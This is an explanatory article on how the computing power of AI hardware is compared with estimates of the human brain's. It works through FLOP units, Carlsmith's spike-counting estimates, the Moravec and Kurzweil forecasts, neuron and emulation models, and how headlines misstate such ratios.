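# Comparing AI computing power with the human brain: why the figures are uncertain and how the public reads them

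## What a compute-to-brain comparison claims, and where the practice began

A compute-to-brain comparison sets a machine's computing power beside that of the human brain, usually as a ratio, as in claims that a chip "matches" one brain or a data centre "equals" several thousand. Company leaders, journalists and researchers who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have all made such comparisons, some of them for decades. Engineers can measure a machine's computing power or calculate it from the design, but researchers can only estimate the brain's, and plausible estimates differ by several factors of ten.

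Recent public statements sometimes omit the figure for the machine, the brain, or both. In June 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote on X that a millionth of the Sun's power would, if AI could use it, be worth "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity", as Business Today (2026) reported. Musk gave no figure for the machines or the brain, but his claim can be roughly checked. A brain runs on about 20 watts, according to a February article in Business Today (2026) that contrasted the brain's low power use with the vast computing clusters behind AI. A millionth of the Sun's output is then more than two billion times the power that eight billion human brains use together. Even if a machine needed a thousand times a brain's power to do the same thinking, the ratio would still be above two million. The arithmetic can therefore support Musk's claim, but it depends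 on a conversion rate from watts to intelligence that he did not state.

The next month a team from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a new memory chip in the journal *Science*, and many readers learned of it from headlines like Neuroscience News' *New Chip Matches Real-Time Human Brain Speed*. The headline refers to the chip's response time, which is under ten milliseconds. The chip reconstructs the folded surface of a brain 50 to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip, according to Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*. Peking University lists surgical navigation and medical imaging among the uses. Modeling a brain quickly is useful, but it is different from doing a brain's work, and the headline's claim doesn't depend on any estimate of a brain's computing power.

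ScienceABC's *The Human Brain Vs. Supercomputers… Which One Wins?* is closer to the classic form. It compares the brain with El Capitan, the California machine that leads the November 2025 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers cited in the article, and concludes that the brain has "more raw computing power than the most impressive supercomputers ever built".

### The computer's figure

Engineers count computing work in floating point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. Suleyman (2026), the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* picturing an office full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. Computing speed is measured in floating point operations per second, or FLOP/s. The press usually writes this as FLOPS, which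 is easy to confuse with FLOP. For example, Live Science's 2024 article *Intel unveils largest-ever AI 'neuromorphic computer' that mimics the human brain* describes a FLOP as an operation "per second".

Suleyman uses both units within a few lines. The largest AI models of 2025 took over 10^26 FLOP to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and Microsoft's Maia 200 chip works at over 10 petaFLOPS, which is 10^16 FLOP/s. Dividing the work by the speed shows that one chip working nonstop at that speed would need about three centuries for one of those training runs, while a hundred thousand chips would need a little over a day. Training here means the one-off computation that produces an AI model, and running means the computation that each use of the finished model takes.

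Because the figures are so large, writers use prefixes, each a thousand times the one before. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so each step in the table below is three orders of magnitude. The last row comes from a Science and Technology Daily headline, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reached 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), and covers the AI computing capacity of a whole country.

| Prefix | Power of ten | In words | A figure of that size | Source |
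|---|---|---|---|---|
| tera | 10^12 | trillion | Nvidia A100 chip, 312 teraFLOPS | Suleyman |
| peta | 10^15 | quadrillion | Microsoft Maia 200 chip, over 10 petaFLOPS | Suleyman |
| exa | 10^18 | quintillion | El Capitan, 1.809 exaFLOPS | ScienceABC |
| zetta | 10^21 | sextillion | China's AI computing capacity, 2.185 zettaFLOPS | Science and Technology Daily |

These figures count different kinds of calculation. The supercomputer ranking uses long, precise numbers, while chip makers tend to quote speeds for calculations on shorter ones.

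Even professional publications sometimes misstate computing speeds by a factor of a thousand. In June 2026 the Chinese supercomputer LineShine took first place in the global rankings from El Capitan. *China's LineShine supercomputer dethrones US' El Capitan* (Shilov, 2026) gives LineShine's speed as more than 2 exaFLOPS, or 2 quintillion calculations per second. The full headline of *Scientific American*'s report, *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* (Kovac, 2026), put the speed at "almost 2 quadrillion", about a thousand times slower. The larger figure must be right, since El Capitan already ran at 1.8 quintillion.

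### The brain's figure

The human brain contains roughly 10^11 neurons, the cells that do most of its signalling. A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to junctions called synapses, through which it affects other neurons. The brain has somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. This signalling isn't made up of floating point operations, so to get a figure in FLOP/s, someone has to decide how much arithmetic a computer would need to do what the signalling achieves.

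The numbers above come from Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, which summarises an investigation for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. The method Carlsmith trusted most, which counts spikes passing through synapses, gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent, and called the science "very far from settled".

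A brain estimate is a figure in FLOP/s that someone offers as enough to do a brain's work. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a builder who wants to make a brick bridge across a river but can study only one existing bridge, which might be steel. The builder may learn that 100,000 bricks would be enough. That is not the same as the smallest number that would be enough, and it would be odd to call it the number of bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Headlines that use "equals" or "matches" present the estimate as if it were a property of the brain, like its weight.

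### From division to headline

Dividing El Capitan's speed, 1.809 × 10^18, by Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 gives about 1,800 brain-equivalents. ScienceABC concludes instead that the brain is ahead. For the same machine speed, that requires a brain estimate above 1.8 × 10^18, about 1,800 times Carlsmith's best guess, though Carlsmith does not rule out a figure that high.

Written out in full, the comparison has five steps:

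1. Someone picks a figure for the computer, in FLOP/s.
2. Someone picks a brain estimate.
3. They divide the one by the other.
4. A writer or editor turns the result into a headline, often leaving the estimate out.
5. A reader concludes something about what the computer can do.

Only the third step is exact. The others involve a choice or an inference, and the last infers an ability from an amount of arithmetic. Musk's post starts from power instead of FLOP/s and goes straight to "intelligence", with no steps in between for the reader to check. With the Peking University chip, readers saw the fourth step without the earlier ones. Dividing the A100's 312 teraFLOPS by Carlsmith's best guess gives about a third of a brain, but somebody who read both headlines about the chip might conclude that the A100 has hundreds of times less computing power than a brain, because one headline said the chip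 matches a brain and the other said it beats an A100 by up to 478 times.

Some headlines that mention the brain involve no ratio of this kind, because "brain-like" describes the machine's design. The processors in Hala Point, the Intel system in the Live Science article, imitate networks of neurons and synapses. Hala Point has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, about one per cent of the human count, and 128 billion artificial synapses, at most about a thousandth of the human count. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware reported on a "brain-like" Chinese supercomputer the size of a mini-fridge, whose selling point was low energy use. A hurried reader could easily think that either machine was supposed to match a brain.

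### Moravec and Kurzweil

The practice began as a way to predict when computers would match the human brain. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the computing power of machines with that of animal and human nervous systems in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and again in a 1998 article. He extended the historical trend in computing power to estimate when it would reach the human level, and in the 1998 article he expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. To estimate the brain's computing power, he started with the retina, assuming that its job is to detect edges and motion. He estimated that this takes 10^9 calculations per second and scaled up to about 10^14 for the whole brain.

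Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, made the method famous. According to the blurb of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), reproduced on the site book excerptise, computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing ability by 2020. In a talk published by Edge as *The Singularity*, Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second and said that $1,000 would buy as much in about twenty years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), according to a review at Fourmilab, he predicted that $1,000 would buy the brain's capacity around 2020 and that machines would become indistinguishable from people in conversation around 2030. By his own account, he derived a lower figure for the brain in that book, about 10^14, and used a range of 10^14 to 10^16 to be conservative.

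Even if the hardware trend is right, the 2020 forecast has no definite result, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ so widely. In 2020, Carlsmith put the price of a V100, then a strong AI chip, at about $10,000 for up to 10^14 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000. That matches the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, but it is a tenth of the figure Kurzweil derived in 2005 and one two-thousandth of the figure in the Edge talk.

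The brain figure also shapes the 2005 book's larger prediction of a "Singularity" around 2045, after which machine intelligence transforms human life. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed the reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found that it rests largely on extrapolating hardware trends, plus a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt society. The reconstruction assumes that $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and that the world spends more than $10^11 a year on computing. Together, these figures imply that the world adds at least 10^25 calculations per second of capacity every year. That equals a billion brains if each performs 10^16 calculations per second, or a hundred billion, more than ten for every person alive, if each performs 10^14.

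In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass a demanding conversation test by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive by 2045. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. A chart near the front of the book plots computing per dollar from 1939 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, but has no line for any brain. Kurzweil makes the comparison in the text instead, writing that merging with AI will give people "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". In an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he brought up the same kind of chart and said that computation "is getting to the point where it can match the best human capabilities".

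That last remark is about ability, and it would be unfair to treat it as a slip. Kurzweil told the interviewers that computing power is necessary but also gave software some of the credit, and in the Edge talk he called software the more controversial part. He and Moravec both accepted from the start that hardware alone would not be enough, a caveat that headlines tend to omit.

### Why people use the comparison

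People have decent reasons for comparing computing power with the brain. Nvidia announced in November 2025 that about eighty new scientific systems had brought a combined "4,500 exaflops of AI performance" (NVIDIA, 2025). It gave no everyday equivalent, and hardly anyone outside the industry can tell whether that figure is large. The brain is at least familiar to every reader.

Computing power can also be compared with things other than the brain. Suleyman imagines everyone on Earth doing one calculation per second, day and night, and says humanity would need about 22 days to do what one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does in a second. This gives a sense of scale without implying anything about thinking, although he later describes linked chips as sharing memory "as if they were a single giant brain". The research group Epoch AI measures data centres in H100 equivalents, after another Nvidia chip,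 and finds that the record for the largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By Suleyman's figures an H100 runs at 989 teraFLOPS, which happens to be almost exactly Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, so Epoch AI's figures would be nearly the same if they were given in brains.

Forecasters compare computers with the brain because it is the one existing system that can do everything people do, so it is evidence about how much computing might suffice. Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's figure for this purpose. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was using it to study when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system. That is a harder test than Moravec's or Kurzweil's, because training a system means running it a great many times. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, played about five million games of Go to learn the game. AI Impacts' *Brain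 performance in TEPS* makes a similar comparison, using a measure of how fast a machine passes messages internally.

A poor estimate of the brain's computing power also matters less in a forecast than in a headline. In Kurzweil's 2024 book, computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. At that pace, a brain estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred moves the forecast date by about nine years, and Carlsmith's full range of four orders of magnitude corresponds to about eighteen years. The same hundredfold error in a headline could equate a computer with a hundred brains when it matches only one.

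## Estimating the brain's computing power by counting signals between neurons

Most estimates of the brain's computing power multiply the number of signals that pass between neurons each second by the number of operations needed to reproduce the effect of one signal. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the full report behind the summary described above, lists nine earlier estimates of this kind, which run from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. They use different figures for how many synapses there are and how often neurons fire, but nearly the same method, so if the method is wrong, all nine are wrong.

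A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites, and these signals change the voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a spike down a single long fibre, the axon, to the synapses at its end. There the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which changes as the brain learns.

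Carlsmith argues that events inside a cell can affect what a person does only if they change the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A program that got every cell's signals right could therefore leave out most of the chemistry behind them. In its simplest form the estimate is then:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOPs per spike

### The three factors

The range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses comes from assuming an average of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The count is uncertain because synapses are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and because they start to decay soon after death.

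The firing rate is more disputed. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and older estimates often used averages of 10 to 100. Ralph Merkle (1989) and Carver Mead (1990) used 10 spikes per second, and Nick Bostrom (1998) used 100. Kurzweil's 1999 book assumed 200 calculations per second for each of 10^14 connections, for a total of 2 × 10^16 per second, which he also quoted in the Edge talk. At one calculation per second per connection, the total would be 10^14.

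Lennie (2003), whose argument Carlsmith relies on, used the brain's energy supply to estimate how often neurons spike. After a spike, a neuron uses energy to pump ions back across its membrane, so the energy supply limits how often neurons can spike. For the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, his estimate was an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. With inputs that all tend to understate the energy a spike takes, the estimate rose only to 0.94. By his calculation, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body does.

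Direct recordings often give higher firing rates, but they may be biased because electrodes tend to pick up the neurons that fire most. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second. He considers 10 possible, though Lennie's estimate would then have to be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

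The last factor is the arithmetic per spike. At minimum, a computer must add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Research that Carlsmith cites suggests that a neuron's voltage carries only six or seven bits of usable precision, so he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, instead of the 32-bit numbers in a standard FLOP.

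With one FLOP per spike, the low end is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s and the high end is 10^15 × 1 × 1 = 10^15 FLOP/s.

### A costlier synapse

Counting a spike's effect on the receiving neuron as a single addition treats that effect as instantaneous. In a real synapse, channels in the membrane open and close, so the effect builds up and fades, and its timing can influence when the neuron next fires. Sarpeshkar (2010) estimates that following this curve for 20 milliseconds takes 40 FLOPs. He adds one FLOP for the synapse's basic multiplication and at least 10 for learning, for a total of about 50 per spike. With 240 trillion synapses and five spikes per second, that makes 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which he offers as a lower bound. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

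Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a model could summarise the curve with little computation or leave it out. Another, Erik De Schutter, pointed out that synapses are unreliable and that many spikes release no chemicals. He considered it an open question whether the brain uses this randomness in ways that would take a lot of computation to reproduce. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves some room for factors nobody has thought of.

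| Factor | Low | High | Orders of magnitude added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 4 |

Half of the range's width comes from the last factor, which is a modelling judgement rather than something measurable in a brain. An average of 10 spikes per second would raise the top of the range to 10^18, and Bostrom's figure of 100 would raise it to 10^19.

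The formula also counts computation only when a spike arrives, but many brain simulations update every synapse at every small step of time. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Multiplying this by the number of FLOPs per update gives the computing power required. At one spike per second or less, at least 999 of every 1,000 updates are for synapses where no spike has arrived.

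Updating every synapse at every time step takes three to four orders of magnitude more computation than counting only spikes. Much of the extra computation comes from the way people write simulations. A large brain simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when a spike arrived. Carlsmith treats the inefficiency as an engineering problem and leaves it out of his range, which would be a mistake if synapses do something important between spikes, as they might during learning.

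### Whether a neuron fires

A computer also has to work out, from all the inputs a neuron receives, whether the neuron fires. This may take roughly as much computation as processing the signals at synapses. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to check each neuron at every time-step, a thousand or more times a second, while it has to process each synapse only once a second or less.

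Neuroscientists have models of the neuron at many levels of detail. The artificial neurons in today's AI systems add up their inputs and apply a very simple function to the sum. Izhikevich (2004) describes a two-equation model that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, from the 1950s, tracks the separate ion currents through the membrane. To model the neuron in much more detail, Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a deep neural network, an AI program with many layers of artificial neurons, to predict what a single neuron from the cortex would do. The table gives Carlsmith's figures for each model, scaled up to 10^11 neurons.

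| Model of one neuron | Arithmetic per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron, as in AI systems | 1 FLOP per 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 FLOPs per millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 FLOPs per 0.1 millisecond | 10^17 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network | about 10^7 FLOPs per millisecond | 10^21 |
| The detailed simulation which that network copied | perhaps 10^10 FLOPs per millisecond | perhaps 10^24 |

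Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary and uses it for his upper estimate. This puts the computation needed for firing at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range as for synapses. Because the two amounts are added rather than multiplied, the range for their total is about as wide.

The case for much higher figures rests on dendrites. Simple models treat them as wires that carry inputs to the cell body, but real dendrites can combine inputs on the way and even produce their own spikes. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that this need not add much computation, because dendrites branch like a tree. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and a model adds them up (1,000 FLOPs) and applies one function to the total (10 FLOPs), for 1,010 FLOPs in all. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell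 body combines the results, the total rises to only 1,120 FLOPs. Since a tree can't have more branch points than inputs, the increase can't exceed about elevenfold.

Carlsmith points out that the argument has a gap because it compares the two models at a single time-step. If synapses need computation only when a spike arrives, but branches need it at every time-step, a hundred branches per neuron could raise the total a hundredfold.

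Beniaguev and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence that counting signals gives too low a figure. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from the cortex and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. Only a network with seven layers, each 128 units wide, did well enough. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty came from those receptors. The seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for the whole brain, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

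Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledged that a network that can predict a neuron isn't necessarily the smallest one that can. The neuron also doesn't have the network's abilities. Carlsmith compares the neuron to a hurricane, which can't do what a supercomputer does, even though forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict it.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the same simulated neuron to the same standard of accuracy with a much smaller network. It replaced the general-purpose network with one that has about twenty internal memories, which fade at different speeds as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. The new network needed about 53,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, compared with about 10 million for the earlier one. A version that first summed neighbouring inputs along each branch needed only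 about 8,000, but it depends on knowing which synapses are neighbours and becomes less accurate when that information is wrong.

A network's parameter count is not its operation count, but the two were close in the original network, which had about 10 million parameters and did about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond. If the network with 8,000 parameters also does about one step per parameter each millisecond, a whole brain would need between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s. That is about a thousandth of the 2020 figure but still more than ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, so a gap remains, at least for anyone who requires a model to predict every spike to the millisecond.

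Whether a brain's abilities depend on that much precision is a separate question. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) analyses recorded activity from several brain regions and species, and finds that models which simply add up the separate effect of each input explain most of the variability. These models are mathematically the same as a standard artificial neuron. This supports the lower estimates in the table, although the models leave some variability unexplained, and Lynn accepts that experiments have found neurons that do something more complicated.

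Another approach is to measure how much a neuron's complexity improves a network's performance. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) builds networks from Spieler and colleagues' artificial neuron and independently varies the number of neurons, their complexity and their connections. If many simple neurons performed better than a few complicated ones with the same total number of parameters, an AI system could match the brain without copying its neurons in detail.

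### Learning and the brain's other signals

The calculation so far treats the synapses' weights as fixed, but a brain can learn new tasks, so an estimate that covers everything a brain can do must include learning. Nobody knows how the brain learns, so Carlsmith uses existing learning rules as a guide to how much computation it might need. A classic rule, in which a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons on either side, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. The method that trains most AI systems roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several interacting variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation by anything from 2 to 30.

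Several of the experts were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning, the same range Carlsmith had already allowed for the synapse, so learning adds no further order of magnitude to the range. Carlsmith still counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, for example, suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses, and an estimate based on them would be higher.

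The brain also passes signals in other ways, and estimates of their contribution rest mostly on speed and number. Hormone-like molecules called neuropeptides spread slowly to whole groups of cells, and a neuron may fire about 400 times before it releases one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as common as neurons, but by one estimate each uses roughly 3 per cent as much energy.

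Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to dismiss because, although they are thought to be rarer than ordinary synapses, a program may need to update them at every time-step. Unless they are about a thousand times rarer, their updates could outnumber the spikes at ordinary synapses. Carlsmith guesses that none of these signals changes the total much, mainly because most specialists who have a view don't expect them to carry the bulk of the brain's information.

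### Levels of brain emulation

All these figures estimate the computing power needed to do what a brain does, but a brain emulation has to meet a stricter standard. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

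The cost of an emulation depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated it for a series of levels, of which Carlsmith reports these:

| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| The small molecules involved in cell chemistry (the metabolome) | 10^25 |
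| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The requirement grows by 28 orders of magnitude from top to bottom. The figures are rough even by the standards of this subject. Carlsmith notes that the one for spiking neurons, 10^18, doesn't fit the method that Sandberg and Bostrom used elsewhere, which would give 10^19 (10^15 synapses, 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 steps per second).

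In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the level of detail needed lay between spiking neurons and the metabolome. Estimates of the computing power required differ by seven orders of magnitude across that range, and the attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

Almost two decades later, Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of which biological details to include "a central, unresolved question". They say that researchers understand too little about the role of glia, particular proteins and electrical connections to know which data to collect first. Each added detail can change the hardware requirement by orders of magnitude, so the requirement has no definite value until researchers settle which details to include.

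Better recordings would help, but no method has yet captured every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Computing power was never the main obstacle to simulating it, but in 2020 there was still no simulation that behaved like a real worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025, models could reproduce some specific behaviours.

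FLOP/s may not be the right thing to count. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian-size brains are now memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights for his own brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time-step. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has as much memory and bandwidth as it needs, and he warns against using his figures to judge whether a particular machine could match a person.

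In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, said that emulating a human brain was "likely a few decades away" and would take something on the order of a whole data centre. A system that only had to do the same tasks as the brain, without copying its machinery, might need much less computing power.

### A higher estimate from 2025

Some recent work puts the brain far above Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, simulated small spherical clusters of neurons, some with as few as five, and extended the results to a whole brain. Their estimate is 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. By this estimate, El Capitan has the computing power of anywhere from 21 brains to less than a third of one.

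The first of the paper's two methods uses the familiar formula of one FLOP per spike at each synapse and gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Ma and Guo multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses and by a firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. This is the highest rate that a neuron could physically sustain, and they apply it to every neuron at once. With 0.1 to 1 spike per second instead, the same multiplication gives 8.6 × 10^12 to 8.6 × 10^14, nearly the same as the simple estimate of 10^13 to 10^15, so the whole difference comes from the firing rate. Ma and Guo also cite Lennie's 2003 paper for the power that the brain spends on computing and communication, about 3 watts, although Lennie argues in that paper that an average of even 13 spikes per second would take more energy than the entire body uses.

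The second method, which gives the highest figure, starts from memory. Ma and Guo calculate that the brain could store 7.5 × 10^18 bytes and assume that it processes all of this information every 50 milliseconds. To get that much storage, they treat two patterns of spikes as different even if their timing differs by only a Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. In real neurons, noise can shift the timing of a spike by milliseconds, and a millisecond is about 40 orders of magnitude longer than a Planck time.

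Replacing the Planck time with one millisecond would lower the top figure only about thirtyfold, to about 2 × 10^17, because information grows with the logarithm of the number of moments a neuron can tell apart. Picking out one moment in a 20-millisecond window takes about 138 bits at the Planck time and about 4 bits at one millisecond. The corrected figure would still rest on the assumption that the brain goes through its entire memory twenty times a second, for which the paper gives no evidence.

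Ma and Guo check their estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s by calculating that it would physically require at least 2.37 watts, which fits within the 3 watts available. But a lower estimate would require less power, so one a thousand times smaller would also pass.

### Two places to start

The experts Carlsmith interviewed mostly had the same facts but still disagreed, and he attributes much of the disagreement to their different starting points. Some start with simple models that have had some success and add detail only when the evidence requires it, while others start with the complexity of the biology and want proof before they leave anything out.

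The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks that something like a simple model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, captures what a neuron contributes. Some cases support him. Certain locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and its intricate chemistry appears to carry out a few ordinary operations, such as multiplication and taking a logarithm, which a computer could do directly. A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters keeps up a steady rhythm, and very different settings of its cells and synapses produce almost the same rhythm, which suggests that a model need not get every setting right.

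Stephen Larson, who worked on the simulated worm, takes the second position. He thinks the sensible default is the most demanding estimate until someone knows how much can safely be left out. He also suspects that the success stories are a biased sample, because the circuits people have managed to explain are the ones that simple models can explain. An experiment by Jonas and Kording (2017) gives some reason for his caution. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a chip whose design engineers know completely. The methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. Methods that miss this in a simple chip may also miss things that matter in a neuron.

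Neither side can prove its case with the tools available, so the conclusion depends heavily on which side bears the burden of proof. Carlsmith leans towards the simple models. He says it may be wise for scientists to keep every detail when they study the brain, but he argues that a high figure should not become the best guess about what they will find just because nobody can rule it out.

He acknowledges that his training is in philosophy, that he didn't try to interview a representative sample of experts, and that those he reached were probably more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole. Several of them told him that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, are shaped partly by gut feeling and by the tradition in which people trained.

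Papers that need a single figure choose different ones. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which considers how many human-like minds the world's computers could run, adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), published four months later, measures a civilisation's computing in brain-equivalents and uses 10^16. It says the question of how much computing a brain does has "no canonical answer" and presents its unit as a convention. For the same data centre, the first paper's figure gives ten times as many brains as the second's.

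## Estimates from brain function, energy limits and communication

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s from counting spikes depends on a judgement about how much arithmetic one spike is equivalent to. Some researchers have tried to avoid that judgement by comparing a part of the brain with a program that does a similar job, working out how much computing the brain's energy supply allows, or measuring how fast the brain moves messages.

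### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, set out the arithmetic behind his estimate from the retina, the paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports differences in brightness, across space or over time, in its own small patch of the image. Moravec counted each report as one detection of an edge or of motion. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second, so:

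1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10^14 instructions per second, or 1,000 for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

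The weak step is the multiplication by 100,000. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the 1980s he had scaled up the same retina figure by the number of neurons and got 10^13. For the later book he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold. His first attempt, in the early 1970s, compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and gave 10^12.

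Moravec's retina estimate of 10^9 can also be scaled up to the whole brain by neuron count, synapse count or energy use. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, and it uses about 4,000 times as much energy. The result ranges from 10^12 to 10^15, depending on the choice. Choosing well requires knowing which of these quantities computing power scales with, and that is close to the original question.

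The retina also differs from the rest of the brain: it probably changes less with experience, has fewer connections and less feedback, and has to let light through. These differences don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. Moravec argued that because sight matters so much to survival, evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, in which case his method overestimates the brain's computing power. Several of the retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly comfortable with scaling up from the retina.

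The starting figure of 10^9 is itself questionable, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates the path of a moving object, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to changes in brightness and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. To capture more of these functions, researchers have trained deep neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the responses of salamander retinas to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with a ceiling of about 0.8 set by how consistently the retina responds to repeated showings. Batty and colleagues (2017) captured about 80 per cent of the explainable variation in the responses of primate retinal cells.

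Carlsmith estimates that these networks need about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s for each output cell, far more than Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second. With a million output cells, the retina alone would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the whole brain would need 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

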